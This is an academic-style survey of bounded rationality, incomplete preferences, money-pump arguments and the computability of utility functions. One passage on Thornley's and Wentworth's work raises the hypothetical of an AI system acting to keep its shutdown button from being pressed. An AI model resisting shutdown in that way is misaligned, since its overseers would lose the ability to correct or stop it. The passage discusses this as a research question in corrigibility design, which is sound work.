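Economists say that a shopper maximises utility subject to a budget. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) argues that saying a bounded agent maximises utility subject to a time limit has no clear meaning for a single menu. A budget removes options from the menu, whereas a time limit restricts the algorithm. For any one menu, some fast algorithm chooses the best option, because it can store the answer, print it when given that menu, and do something easy for any other input. The same method works for any finite collection of menus. Requiring an algorithm to be tractable therefore restricts how its choices vary across an unlimited range of menus, but not what it chooses from any one of them.

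Camara allows one exception. If a theorist knows which search algorithm an agent uses, she can stop it after a fixed number of steps and take the best option found so far. But a different algorithm might have found a better option in the same time.

The trivial machines in the prime-number example raise the same difficulty. Halpern and colleagues avoid it by modelling the agent's uncertainty about the answer, and bounded optimality does so by judging a program across all the environments it might face. If there is only one menu, the best program may well just print a stored answer, which is sensible for a machine with only one task. When there are many menus, the machine's memory limits how many answers a program can store. "The best choice Ines can make in an hour" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what she knows, or what machine she is and which other decisions the same program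 has to handle.

### When the constrained problem is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Johan Kwisthout and colleagues object to this view because adding a constraint can make a problem harder. With unlimited time, Ines can settle each clause of her contract separately if its value doesn't depend on the others. But if each clause takes a different number of hours to negotiate and she has only 40, choosing the most valuable set of clauses that fits is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. A psychologist who says that she makes the best use of limited time may therefore be attributing to her a harder calculation than the one she would face with unlimited time.

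Defenders often reply that people only behave as if they had solved the problem. In a 2018 paper, van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues examined five interpretations of "as if" and concluded that none avoids the difficulty. They have a good case, because if Ines's choices matched the exact optimum for every possible list of clauses, some process in her would be solving the knapsack problem.

A better reply is to make a weaker claim. For the knapsack problem, polynomial-time algorithms can come within any chosen percentage of the best value, though this isn't true of every NP-hard problem. The objection also has less force against bounded optimality, which compares only programs that the machine can run. A program can be bounded-optimal without solving every knapsack problem exactly, as long as no other program on that machine does better on average. Finding such a program could still be intractable,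 so the objection applies mainly to explanations that assume a designer, evolution or learning has already found one.

### Heuristics fitted to an environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer rejects optimisation under constraints. In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), Gigerenzer and Peter Todd argue that it can require more knowledge and calculation than ordinary optimisation, since the agent must also weigh the costs and benefits of every further search. They propose that people instead have a collection of simple rules, each of which works well in certain environments. One such rule is take-the-best. To judge which of two cities is larger, for example, a person checks the most reliable clue first and moves to the next only if the first doesn't distinguish the cities.

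Gigerenzer also denies that saving effort with a simple rule necessarily reduces accuracy. In a comparison on twenty data sets, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein found that multiple regression, which estimates a weight for every clue, fitted the original data slightly better than take-the-best (77% against 75%). On new cases, however, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%. When data are limited, the estimated weights partly reflect chance features of the sample, so a method that uses less information can predict better.

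These results are good evidence against telling people to use all the available information, but they fit well with bounded optimality. If take-the-best does better than regression in the environments an agent will face, the formula for *l*_opt ranks it higher, even without counting the effort it saves. Similarly, as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, someone who values keeping to her plans can usually maximise expected utility by carrying them out.

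The charge of excessive calculation can also apply to Gigerenzer's own proposal. In 2018, Maria Otworowska, van Rooij and colleagues argued that adapting a collection of heuristics to an environment is intractable in general. Gigerenzer therefore cannot appeal to evolution or learning any more easily than Russell and Subramanian can, unless the structure of the environments makes adaptation easier.

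Gigerenzer's argument is stronger when nobody can list the possible environments or give them probabilities. The sum that defines *l*_opt then has no definite value, and calling a procedure optimal adds nothing to a report of how it performed. A supporter of bounded optimality can reply that it is just as hard to predict which heuristic will fit such an environment. Take-the-best predicted better than regression on the twenty data sets, but that result doesn't show whether another rule would have done better still, or how either method would do on the next problem.

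## Whether choosers without a complete ordering lose over a series of choices

A gap in a preference ordering need not cause trouble in a single decision. Ines can take any maximal job, and *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) concludes that the small-improvement test need not reveal any problem for rational choice. The case against gaps therefore depends on a series of decisions, in which choices that each seem acceptable can add up to a loss.

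### A loss that preferences permit

Omar has an offer of a law job at $100,000. A recruiter can also place him in a museum post, or in the same law job at $99,000. He prefers the better-paid law job to the worse-paid one, but he can't rank the museum post against either. The recruiter tells him in advance about two swaps:

1. He may give up the $100,000 law job for the museum post. If he refuses, he keeps the law job and the series ends.
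2. If he accepts, he may then give up the museum post for the $99,000 law job.

The first swap seems permissible, because he would be giving up the law job for something he doesn't consider worse. At the second, he has no preference between the two jobs, so he may take either. But if he makes both swaps, he ends up with the law job at $99,000 when he could have had it at $100,000.

Omar's preferences never require him to accept either swap, whereas the candidate's preferences in the cyclic money pump required her to accept each losing trade. He could stop at the museum post, which he doesn't consider worse than his original job. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls such a pump "non-forcing" and concedes that it is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the recruiter may only end up moving Omar to the museum post.

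### How Gustafsson forces the loss

Gustafsson argues that the first swap is irrational all the same:

1. It would be irrational for Omar to accept both swaps knowingly, because he would be paying for something he could have kept for free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices must be irrational.
3. The second choice can't be the irrational one. The $100,000 job is out of reach by then, and only the options still within reach should matter.
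4. So if Omar accepts both swaps, his mistake is the first. Whether that swap is rational can't depend on what he will in fact do later, so it is a mistake even if he goes on to keep the museum post.

So if Omar is cautious, he keeps his law job, and the pump fails. But his caution costs him money in a longer series of offers. Suppose the museum job pays $60,000, and he still couldn't rank it against the law jobs if it paid $59,000. He holds the $100,000 law job, and the series ends as soon as he accepts an offer.

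| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law job at $99,000 | Goes to offer 2 |
| 2 | Law job at $98,000 | Goes to offer 3 |
| 3 | Museum post at $60,000 | Goes to offer 4 |
| 4 | Museum post at $59,000 | Keeps the law job at $100,000 |

Omar works backwards. At offer 4 he might take either job, so refusing offer 3 could leave him with the museum post at $59,000 and can't get him anything he prefers to the post at $60,000. He would therefore accept offer 3. At offer 2 he might take the law job at $98,000 or hold out for the museum post, so refusing offer 1 could leave him with the law job at $98,000 and can't get him anything he prefers to the one at $99,000. This time his preferences and his caution together force him to accept offer 1, and he gives up $1,000 for nothing.

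The argument assumes that the gap in Omar's preferences remains after small pay cuts in either job, which is plausible. It also assumes that an option he has turned down should not influence his later choices, which is more doubtful.

### Remembering what one has turned down

Thornley, who disputed the "coherence theorems", rejects that assumption. He proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences should never choose an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, Omar can give up the $100,000 law job for the museum post, but he won't then take the law job at $99,000.

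The policy also protects him in the longer series. Once he has refused the museum post at $60,000, he won't take it at $59,000, so refusing offer 3 leaves him with his original job. He also won't take the law job at $98,000 after refusing it at $99,000. Refusing offer 1 therefore leads either to the museum post at $60,000 or to his original job. One of these is better than the law job at $99,000 and neither is worse, so he refuses offer 1 and loses nothing.

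Thornley shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and reasons backwards. Suppose Omar has given up the law job for a choice between P and Q, and P is worse than the law job. The policy then requires him to take Q, which would go against his preferences only if he preferred P to Q. But in that case Q would also be worse than the law job, by transitivity, and he would have kept the law job because he would have foreseen that both options were worse.

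Petersen (2023) develops this idea into a general rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent is "invulnerable" if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit that. Its preferences may be incomplete and needn't be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next.

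The rule builds on strong maximality, a way of choosing from a single menu that Richard Bradley (2015) proposed. The agent discards every option to which it prefers another, then discards any option it considers exactly as good as a discarded one, and repeats this until nothing more goes. Bradley proves that the condition on cycles is exactly what guarantees that something is left. Petersen applies the test to whole plans. At any point, the agent may follow a plan if:

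1. the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
2. no other plan that passes this test was acceptable earlier, when this one was not.

At the start, Omar can see that his plans lead to three possible results. He discards the law job at $99,000 because he prefers the same job at $100,000. The other two results are acceptable. After the first swap, the museum post and the $99,000 law job both meet condition 1, but only the museum post was acceptable at the start, so he keeps it.

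Petersen proves that, in a finite series that the agent fully understands, an agent following this rule ends up only with outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start, and can reach any of them. The result extends to series with chance events if the agent's preferences between plans don't change along the way and it values a plan by what the plan prescribes in each eventuality. For an agent that plans afresh at each step, the result needs one more assumption, that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. For an agent that reasons backwards, the result doesn't need this assumption but still needs condition 2, because backward reasoning with strong maximality alone doesn't always prevent a loss.

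Omar could also avoid the loss without keeping track of past offers, by picking one utility function from the set that represents his preferences and using it throughout. Suppose one function gives the museum post the same utility as a law job at $90,000, and another gives it the same utility as a law job at $120,000. With the first he keeps his law job, and with the second he takes the museum post and stays there. Both rank the law job higher at $100,000 than at $99,000, so neither can leave him with the pay cut. But he would then act as if his preferences had no gap. Using the first function, he would give up almost $10,000 a year to move from the museum to the $100,000 law job, though his preferences don't favour the move.

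### Sunk costs and memory

Suppose Omar's sister has the same preferences and must also choose between the museum post and the law job at $99,000, but nobody offered her the job at $100,000. Under Thornley's policy she may take either, while Omar must take the museum post. Gustafsson objects to making a rule like this a requirement of rationality. He argues that the better law job is a sunk cost, and that Omar lost his reason for avoiding the worse one when the better one was no longer available.

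That is a good objection to the claim that Omar must follow the policy, but it doesn't show that he must not follow it. Gustafsson accepts that either choice at the second swap is permissible, so Omar needs some way to decide, and he can use his memory of past offers. If he knows that he will always keep the museum post, he risks no loss by making the first swap. Gustafsson replies that the argument for caution doesn't depend on what Omar expects to do. This makes the argument less convincing, because it implies that Omar should refuse a swap he knows is harmless.

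The policy requires memory, but Omar doesn't have to remember everything he has turned down. Once he has refused law jobs at $100,000 and $99,000, he can forget the $99,000 job, because anything worse than it is also worse than the $100,000 job. He has to remember only the maximal options among those he has refused. There is never more than one of these if his ordering is complete and has no ties, but if it has gaps, there can be as many as the largest set of options that are all incomparable with each other.

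Suppose Omar faces ten careers that he can't rank against each other, each available at a high, middle or low salary. For each career, he must remember whether he has refused the high salary, refused only the middle one, or refused neither. That gives 3^10 = 59,049 possible records, compared with 30 if he had a complete ordering of the thirty jobs. This is a large increase on Salant's measure, which counts the states of a machine, but the record takes only 16 bits of ordinary computer memory.

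Other gaps in a preference ordering take more memory to handle. Suppose jobs differ in twenty desirable features, and Omar prefers one job to another only if it has every feature the other has and at least one more. Then he can't rank any two jobs that have different sets of ten features, and there are 184,756 such sets. His record can't be longer than the list of offers he has refused, so it stays short if he gets few offers. But an agent that trades constantly may run out of space, and once it forgets an offer, it can lose by accepting something worse. An agent that keeps to one utility function needs much less memory, since it has to remember only which function it picked.

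Bewley's rule of keeping the status quo unless something is strictly better requires no memory. Following it, Omar would refuse the first swap. If his preferences are transitive, he can never end up with anything worse than he started with. But he would also refuse to take the museum post as a step towards a law job at $101,000, even if he knew the second swap was coming.

Missing a gain isn't always irrational. Gustafsson describes an endless series of offers in which each swap brings more money, but anyone who accepts them all must give everything back and pay a fee. An agent with sensible preferences has to stop somewhere, and wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later. Omar can't defend missing a gain this way, because two swaps would get him the $101,000 job.

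### Trades that the agent did not foresee

Thornley's proof assumes that the agent knows the offers in advance. Suppose Omar gives up his law job for the museum post, the museum unexpectedly closes, and the recruiter has only the law jobs at $99,000 and $98,000 left. Both are worse than the one he gave up, so the policy, taken literally, forbids both. Petersen's rule handles this case better. Its condition 2 compares a plan only with others that are still available, so Omar takes the job at $99,000.

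A different surprise can cause a loss that memory could not prevent. Suppose Omar keeps his $100,000 law job and then learns that the museum post would have led to a law job at $101,000. He has missed a gain, but he could have made the same mistake with complete preferences if he had been indifferent between the law job and the museum post. Petersen reasonably attributes such losses to ignorance, since the gap in Omar's preferences did not cause them.

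Memory does help when Omar takes the museum post, expects no further offers, and is then offered the law job at $99,000. He remembers the job at $100,000 and refuses. But this means he reliably chooses the museum post over a job he can't rank against it. If this happened often enough, his past choices might settle so many comparisons that he would act as if his ordering were complete. Petersen calls this "trammelling".

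### Whether the gaps close over time

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to close them. They were responding to Thornley's proposal to use such gaps to design an AI system that won't resist being shut down. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and have the following utilities.

| Topping | John | David |
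|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

From time to time someone offers to replace John and David's pizza with another, chosen at random, and either friend can veto the swap. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of those. John vetoes swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They can therefore miss a chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both of them prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

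The friends can do better with a contract in which John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. This might be unfair to David if the second kind of offer is more common. Suppose John's concession would turn mushroom into anchovy in 10% of cases, and David's would turn anchovy into pepperoni in 20%. They can agree to toss a coin at the start and hold David to his concession only if it lands heads. On average, the amount of anchovy stays the same, while pepperoni replaces mushroom in 10% of cases. Each friend gains 0.1 in expected utility.

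Wentworth and Lorell extend the argument to any agent that prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. Omar is in this position with the two law jobs and the museum post. Such an agent can fill in its missing preferences at random, with probabilities chosen so that its only expected change is from worse options to better ones. An agent with no such triple of options already behaves like a utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent's preferences will keep changing until a single utility function represents them.

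They present this as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. The friends look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is odd unless someone else, such as a designer, sets their preferences beforehand. If they also look ahead when they trade, the value of holding a mushroom pizza depends on who might want it later, so the contract has to change with time and new information. And if John and David disagree about which offers are likely, they may not find probabilities that suit them both.

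The argument works well against an agent that refuses every swap it doesn't strictly prefer, as the friends do and as Bewley's rule requires. It has less force against an agent that follows Petersen's rule. Such an agent already plans its choices among incomparable options and never chooses a plan when a better one is available, so no contract would give it a sure improvement.

Petersen also denies that this agent's gaps close. A mule that can't compare hay with water may start walking towards the hay. We can then predict where it will end up, but it was free to choose either. Petersen proves that if no new outcomes appear, choices between incomparable outcomes stay as open as they were. If new outcomes do appear, some choices remain open. If we sort the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and no two from different classes, at least one outcome from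 each class stays open, however many choices the agent faces.

That guarantee requires comparability to be transitive. Omar can compare a museum post at $300,000 with both his law job and the museum post at $60,000, but he can't compare the law job with the $60,000 post. Most people's preference gaps are like this, because a large enough improvement to one option usually settles which is better, so their options can't be sorted into separate classes that are comparable only within themselves.

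In a discussion of Petersen's proofs, Wentworth objected that an agent following the rule picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour the plan. Wentworth cares about how an AI system behaves when it must not interfere with its own shutdown, and a system committed to a plan might try to keep its shutdown button from being pressed. Thornley's proposal puts further conditions on the agent, so this objection doesn't refute it.

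Wentworth is right about behaviour within a single series. If John and David can randomise over plans for a finite series, any plan that can't be improved for one without harming the other also maximises some weighted average of their utilities. With equal weights, pepperoni scores 2.5, anchovy 2 and mushroom 1.5, which is the ranking their contract produces. But their preferences don't determine the weights. Two other friends with the same tastes could settle on different weights, and so could John and David the next time they order pizza. An observer who models the pair as a single utility maximiser will therefore predict their choices well for the rest of this evening, but may be wrong about their choices the next time.

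### Planning ahead with a shortlist

Unlike Omar, the arbitrator who uses a rational shortlist makes pairwise choices that form a cycle. He chooses x over y because nobody loses by it, and he chooses y over z and z over x on grounds of fairness. The proofs of Thornley and Petersen therefore don't cover him.

He could plan by backward induction, but this fails in Gustafsson's pump with the payment at the start. The arbitrator holds x and may pay a small fee to keep it, before he gets the chance to swap it for y and then for z. If the fee is so small that he still chooses x over y, he reasons as the candidate for the university post did, and pays.

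He could instead apply his shortlist at each step to every result he can still get. At the start, x eliminates both y and x with the fee, and z then beats x on fairness. He refuses to pay, reaches the same conclusion at the next step, and gets z for free. But this method fails in another series, where he must either take x at once or go on to choose between y and z. He passes up x, planning to choose z. Once x is no longer available, y stays on the shortlist, and he takes it because he thinks it fairer than z. He ends up with y when he could have had x, which is better for someone and worse for nobody.

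| Series | Backward induction | New plan at each step | Keeping to the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay to keep x, or take y, or choose between x and z | Pays for x | z | z |
| Take x, or choose between y and z | x | y | z |

To protect himself in both series, the arbitrator must look ahead and also either keep to his plan or let x go on eliminating y after he has turned x down. This is more demanding than Thornley's policy, under which Omar only has to decide between options when he has no preference. The arbitrator must take z over y, although he would choose y if he considered only those two. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to follow a plan against one's present preference. That objection is weaker if, as Mandler suggests, a choice between two options needn't express a judgement about which is better.

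### Rational agents and actual agents

If Gustafsson's argument against gaps succeeds, it applies to every agent, including one that will never meet the recruiter. But a bounded agent could have the complete preferences the argument requires without storing a ranking of all its options. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one compared them, so a procedure that could rank any pair would be enough. A pocket calculator similarly uses a short procedure to add numbers instead of storing the sum of every pair.

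The prediction that capable agents will have complete preferences needs further premises. The agents must actually face series of choices like Omar's, and the losses must be large enough to be worth avoiding. Whatever shapes the agents must also remove the losses by filling in their preferences, although a memory or a habit of keeping to plans could remove them too. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a designer, evolution or AI training might fill in the preferences. The prediction has some support, because one utility function takes less memory to store than a long record of refusals. We would then expect gaps to close where an agent trades often, such as between currencies, and to last where it chooses once or twice in a lifetime, such as between careers.

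Markets provide a rough test. If a market as a whole has gaps like those of John and David, someone could earn a fee by arranging contracts that close them. Wentworth and Lorell note that most economists deny that real markets behave like a single utility maximiser, and ask why those economists haven't become rich by arranging such contracts. Perhaps the profits are there and nobody has claimed them, but it seems more likely that the contracts are expensive to design and explain. In that case, gaps can persist even among skilled traders with a lot of money at stake.

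## Which orderings and utility functions an algorithm can compute

An agent can have a complete ordering without storing it if it has a procedure to rank any two options it meets. For some orderings no such procedure exists, even with unlimited time and memory. Most results of this kind depend on how many options there are and how the agent learns what they are, though some economists think the results undermine the standard theory of rational choice.

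### Finite tables and the halting problem

A table can store any ordering of finitely many options, so every such ordering is computable, even if nobody knows what the table should contain. For example, one ordering of the finitely many programs of at most a hundred symbols places those that eventually halt above those that run forever, with ties within each group. Some table stores this ordering, though perhaps nobody could say which table it is.

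No finite table covers programs of every length, and no algorithm can rank them all either. The reason is the halting problem:

1. Suppose an algorithm H takes any program and any input, and correctly reports whether the program halts on that input.
2. A programmer could use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P halts when its input is its own text. If P halts, D goes into an endless loop. If P doesn't halt, D halts.
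3. Now run D on its own text. It loops if H reports that it halts, and it halts if H reports that it loops. H is wrong either way, so there is no such algorithm.

An algorithm that computed the ordering could replace H. To decide whether a program halts on a given input, it would build the input into the program and compare the result with a program known to loop forever. The first program ranks strictly higher exactly when it halts. The ordering is complete and transitive, and a simple utility function represents it by assigning 1 to programs that halt and 0 to the rest, but no algorithm can compute either the ordering or the function.

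An algorithm can still confirm that a program is better than the endless loop by running the program until it halts. But running a program can never confirm a tie, because a program that has run for a million steps without halting might still halt on the next one.

### Ties that no algorithm can confirm

The same thing happens with utilities that are real numbers. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so an algorithm has to work with approximations. A number is computable if some algorithm can approximate it to any desired precision. Suppose the law firm has a utility of 0.6 for Ines. The orchestra's utility is also 0.6 unless a certain program halts, in which case it is 0.6 + 2^−*n*, where *n* is the step at which the program halts. The orchestra's utility is computable, since running the program for *k* steps determines it to within 2^−*k*. But an algorithm that could always tell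 whether the orchestra's utility is higher than the firm's would solve the halting problem. Close enough approximations will reveal any difference between two utilities but can't show that they are equal.

If Ines insists on an exact answer, she may therefore compare two tied jobs forever. She can avoid this by accepting a tolerance. Suppose she approximates each utility to within 0.01 and treats two jobs as tied if the approximations differ by less than 0.1. This procedure always ends. But if three jobs have utilities of 0, 0.07 and 0.14, she treats the first and second as tied, and the second and third as tied, but not the first and third. Her apparent indifference isn't transitive, even though the utilities order the jobs completely.

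This can leave her worse off if she accepts any swap between jobs that look tied. She might go from 0.14 to 0.07 and then to 0, and over a long enough chain of swaps she could lose any amount. One remedy is to halve both the tolerance and the approximation error after every swap. She then loses at most 0.12 on the first swap, 0.06 on the second, and so on, so her total loss stays below 0.24 however many swaps she makes, though each comparison takes more work than the last.

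She could also write down one approximation for each job and always prefer the job with the higher number. These approximations are finite decimals, so she can compare them exactly, and the ordering is complete and transitive. It may put two jobs in the wrong order if their true utilities are within 0.02 of each other. It may also rank the same job differently if it is described differently, because two methods of approximating a number can give slightly different results. These problems are small, so the impossibility of confirming ties is a weak objection to maximising utility in practice.

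### Too many options, or too many menus

*An Impossibility Result Concerning the Theory of Decision-Making* (Kramer, 1967) was an early argument that a finite automaton can't choose rationally over an unlimited range of options. A finite automaton is much weaker than a Turing machine because it has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. For example, suppose an automaton with 1,000 states reads two salaries of any size, one after the other, and must pick the higher. Among 1,001 possible first salaries, spaced £10 apart, at least two must leave it in the same state. If the second salary falls between those two, the automaton gives the same answer whichever of them it read first, so it is wrong in one of the cases.

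Salant's count of the states needed to maximise an ordering, *n* − 1 for *n* options, also has no upper limit as *n* grows. A Turing machine avoids this problem because it can write the first salary on its tape. Kramer's result therefore shows that a fixed memory is too small for an unlimited domain, not that rational choice is impossible. The number of options matters more here than the length of the search. *Decisions over Sequences* (Bhardwaj and Chatterjee, 2022) proves that with finitely many options, an automaton can carry out any computable rule for choosing from an endless sequence of them.

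In 1985 Alain Lewis extended the impossibility to Turing machines, concluding that no algorithm could carry out a nontrivial rational choice rule on every menu in the very large family Lewis considered. Menus can prevent an algorithm from carrying out a rule even when the ordering is simple. Suppose an agent chooses among the whole numbers from 0 upwards, prefers every positive number to 0, and is indifferent among the positive ones. It learns about each menu from a program that reports whether any given number is on it.

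For any program M, consider a menu that always contains 0 and also contains *n* if M halts at exactly step *n*. Running M for five steps shows whether 5 is on the menu. An agent that prefers larger numbers should choose 0 exactly when M never halts. Although each menu has at most two options and any two numbers are easy to compare, no algorithm can choose correctly from every menu of this kind.

More memory wouldn't help this agent, but getting the menu as a finite list would, because the agent could then look through it for a positive number. Ines receives her three offers in this form. An impossibility result of this kind therefore shows that no single algorithm can handle every menu in a family, which is a problem only for a theory that requires an agent to handle them all.

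### Computable preferences and utilities

The results are more encouraging for consumers. *Computability of Preference, Utility, and Demand* (Richter and Wong, 1996) considers a shopper who chooses quantities of several goods, where every price and quantity is a computable number. Her strict preference is called computable if some algorithm answers "yes" exactly when she prefers the first of two bundles to the second. If she doesn't, the algorithm may run forever. Under this definition, her preference is computable if and only if some computable utility function represents it.

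To construct the utility function, Richter and Wong avoid ties entirely:

1. They list bundles with rational quantities, chosen so that whenever the shopper prefers one bundle to another, some listed bundle falls strictly between the two.
2. They give each listed bundle a fraction between 0 and 1, with higher fractions for preferred bundles.
3. To find the utility of a new bundle, they compare it with more and more listed bundles, and spend more and more steps on each comparison. A listed bundle that turns out to be better gives an upper limit on the utility, and one that turns out to be worse gives a lower limit. They stop when the limits are close enough together.

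The theorem assumes that if the shopper prefers X to Y, then for any third bundle Z she either prefers X to Z or prefers Z to Y. Ines's preferences fail this condition when X is the improved legal offer, Y is the old one and Z is the orchestra. The theorem therefore assumes completeness and does not apply to an agent whose ordering has gaps.

A shopper with a computable utility function may still be unable to find a best bundle. Richter and Wong cite examples, going back to Georg Kreisel in 1958, of computable utility functions for which no bundle with computable quantities is the best one she can afford. This is more serious than Kramer's impossibility because it can arise for one shopper with one budget. She can still get as close as she likes to the highest utility.

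The difficulty disappears if her utility function is quasiconcave, which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of the two. As she raises the utility she requires towards the highest level she can afford, fewer bundles qualify. If they shrink towards a single point, an algorithm can locate it. Otherwise she has many best bundles, including some with computable quantities. If the best bundle is unique for every budget, a single algorithm finds it for all prices and incomes.

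Computability is also hard to test. Suppose a shopper always spends her whole income, and a finite record of her purchases reveals no cycle of preferences. Richter and Wong prove that some computable utility function fits the record, so no such record could show that she was maximising an uncomputable one. With infinitely many observations, a computable fit is no longer guaranteed.

Lotteries allow a similar construction. An algorithm can't confirm that Ines considers a 60% chance of the orchestra exactly as good as the firm, but it can discover that she prefers the firm to a 59% chance of the orchestra, and a 61% chance to the firm, and then narrow the range. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild (2024) assumes that an agent satisfies the usual axioms, including completeness, and that for any lottery with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities,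 an algorithm can list the lotteries the agent ranks above it and those the agent ranks below it. (With infinitely many lotteries the lists are more complicated, but the idea is the same.) An algorithm can then compute a utility function whose expected value the agent maximises, even if the outcomes are all possible sums of money.

Velupillai (2010), in *Foundations of Boundedly Rational Choice and Satisficing Decisions*, argues that economists should begin with satisficing and treat maximising as a special case. Velupillai reads Herbert Simon's work as a theory of decision problems in the logician's sense, which are yes-or-no questions that an algorithm may or may not be able to settle. For example, someone choosing a contract would ask whether any contract meets her demands instead of looking for the best one.

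Changing the question in this way doesn't make it computable, because an agent who will settle for any positive number still can't tell, in general, whether a given menu built from M contains one. Simon made a more modest claim in a 2000 letter to Velupillai, where he called Turing computability "an outer boundary" on theories of rationality. The limits on what a computer can solve in a reasonable time, first in the worst case and then on average, fall inside that boundary, and what people manage in experiments falls inside those limits. A theory must be wrong as a description of people if it requires them to compute the uncomputable, but it may still require far more than they can do even if everything it requires is computable.

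### Choosing between descriptions

An agent that learns about its options from descriptions may not notice when two descriptions fit the same thing. If the descriptions are programs in an ordinary programming language, no algorithm can always determine whether two of them have the same result. For example, suppose one program prints "firm" at once, and another first runs a program M and prints "firm" if M halts. The two have the same result exactly when M halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every M. In Savage's theory, the agent ranks acts rather than descriptions of them, so the theory can't represent mistakes of this kind.

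In Blume and colleagues' theory, which doesn't require complete preferences, the agent chooses between the descriptions themselves. These are short programs such as "if the orchestra keeps its grant, audition; otherwise, sign with the firm". If the agent's preferences between programs satisfy certain axioms, a theorist can use them to construct the possible states of the world, the outcomes, the probabilities and the utilities. The theorist doesn't have to specify the states or outcomes in advance.

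Their main example is an experiment on lung cancer treatments that Barbara McNeil and colleagues published in 1982. One group read how many of 100 patients survive surgery or radiation therapy, and another read how many die.

| Description | Surgery | Radiation | Preferred radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive after treatment, one year and five years | 90, 68, 34 | 100, 77, 22 | 18% |
| Dead after treatment, one year and five years | 10, 32, 66 | 0, 23, 78 | 44% |

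The two descriptions convey the same facts, but the axioms do not require an agent to recognise this. Blume and colleagues therefore give each agent a "theory", a list of statements the agent takes to be certain. A more sophisticated reader's theory would include the statement that 34 patients are alive exactly when 66 are dead, so that reader would treat the two descriptions alike. The model can also include impossible states, in which a statement and its negation are both true, or neither is.

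Their programming language avoids the halting problem because it has no loops and only finitely many basic yes-or-no questions. A computer can therefore tell whether two programs always lead to the same choice by checking every combination of answers. With a hundred questions, that could mean 2^100 combinations, so an agent may still miss equivalences that are computable in principle. The model describes such an agent precisely, but she still faces the consequences. A patient whose preferences satisfy all the axioms might have surgery only because a doctor described it in terms of survival.

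### Values without a utility function

Savage's agent has a utility for every complete outcome and derives the value of everything else from those utilities. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, argues that this order is backwards for an agent that has to compute. In Demski's example, an agent can press a button on any day. Its utility is 10 if it ever presses the button and −10 if it never does.

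A complete history of this agent is an endless string of 0s, with a 1 on the day it presses the button. Suppose an algorithm could approximate the utility of any history to within 1. For the string with no 1, it must output a number near −10 after reading finitely many digits, say the first thousand. It must then give the same output for a history in which the agent presses the button on day 1,001, whose utility is 10. So the utility function is uncomputable, although it is easy to understand. More generally, a computable utility function can't depend on whether something ever happens in an endless future, unless the importance of later events shrinks towards zero.

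Demski's alternative is a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and values to events, such as "I press the button this week", and needs no list of complete histories. The values must fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

*V*(A or B) = [*P*(A)*V*(A) + *P*(B)*V*(B)] / [*P*(A) + *P*(B)],

so the value of a broader event is the average of the values of its parts, weighted by their probabilities.

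Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will press the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its expected utility is 0. After *n* days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button has fallen to 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
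| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |

The agent can do these calculations without inspecting an endless history. It can also see that pressing the button today is worth 10, so it presses the button.

In a review of Demski's post, Vanessa Kosoy objects that the probabilities in this example are unusually convenient. Suppose instead that someone picks a program at random, and the agent presses the button on day *n* if the program halts at step *n*. An algorithm can compute the probability that the agent presses the button within any given number of days. But the probability that the agent ever presses it is the probability that a random program halts, which is called Chaitin's constant and is uncomputable. Assigning values to events therefore doesn't always remove the difficulty.

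Kosoy also doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, since the theory of agents with computable ones is far from complete. If a utility function isn't continuous, there may be no best plan. Suppose pressing the button on day *n* were worth 10 − 1/*n*. Waiting another day would always be worth slightly more, but never pressing it would be the worst choice. Demski replied that an agent could aim to limit its loss instead of finding an optimum, and that a theory of rational preferences shouldn't exclude preferences that people might have.

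Kosoy's example shows that coherent expectations are not always easier to compute than utilities. But they are in Demski's example, so an agent can have coherent values without a computable utility function. How much this matters depends on whether anyone cares about an endless future in this way. If the button stopped working after a thousand years, an algorithm could read the whole relevant history and compute its utility.

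### Learning to value what one cannot compute

Demski prefers to explain coherent expectations by logical induction, a theory that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. In this theory, an agent assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them. Each day, imaginary traders that follow fast algorithms may buy and sell bets on these statements at prices equal to the agent's probabilities. A bet pays 1 if its statement is true. The agent meets the theory's criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

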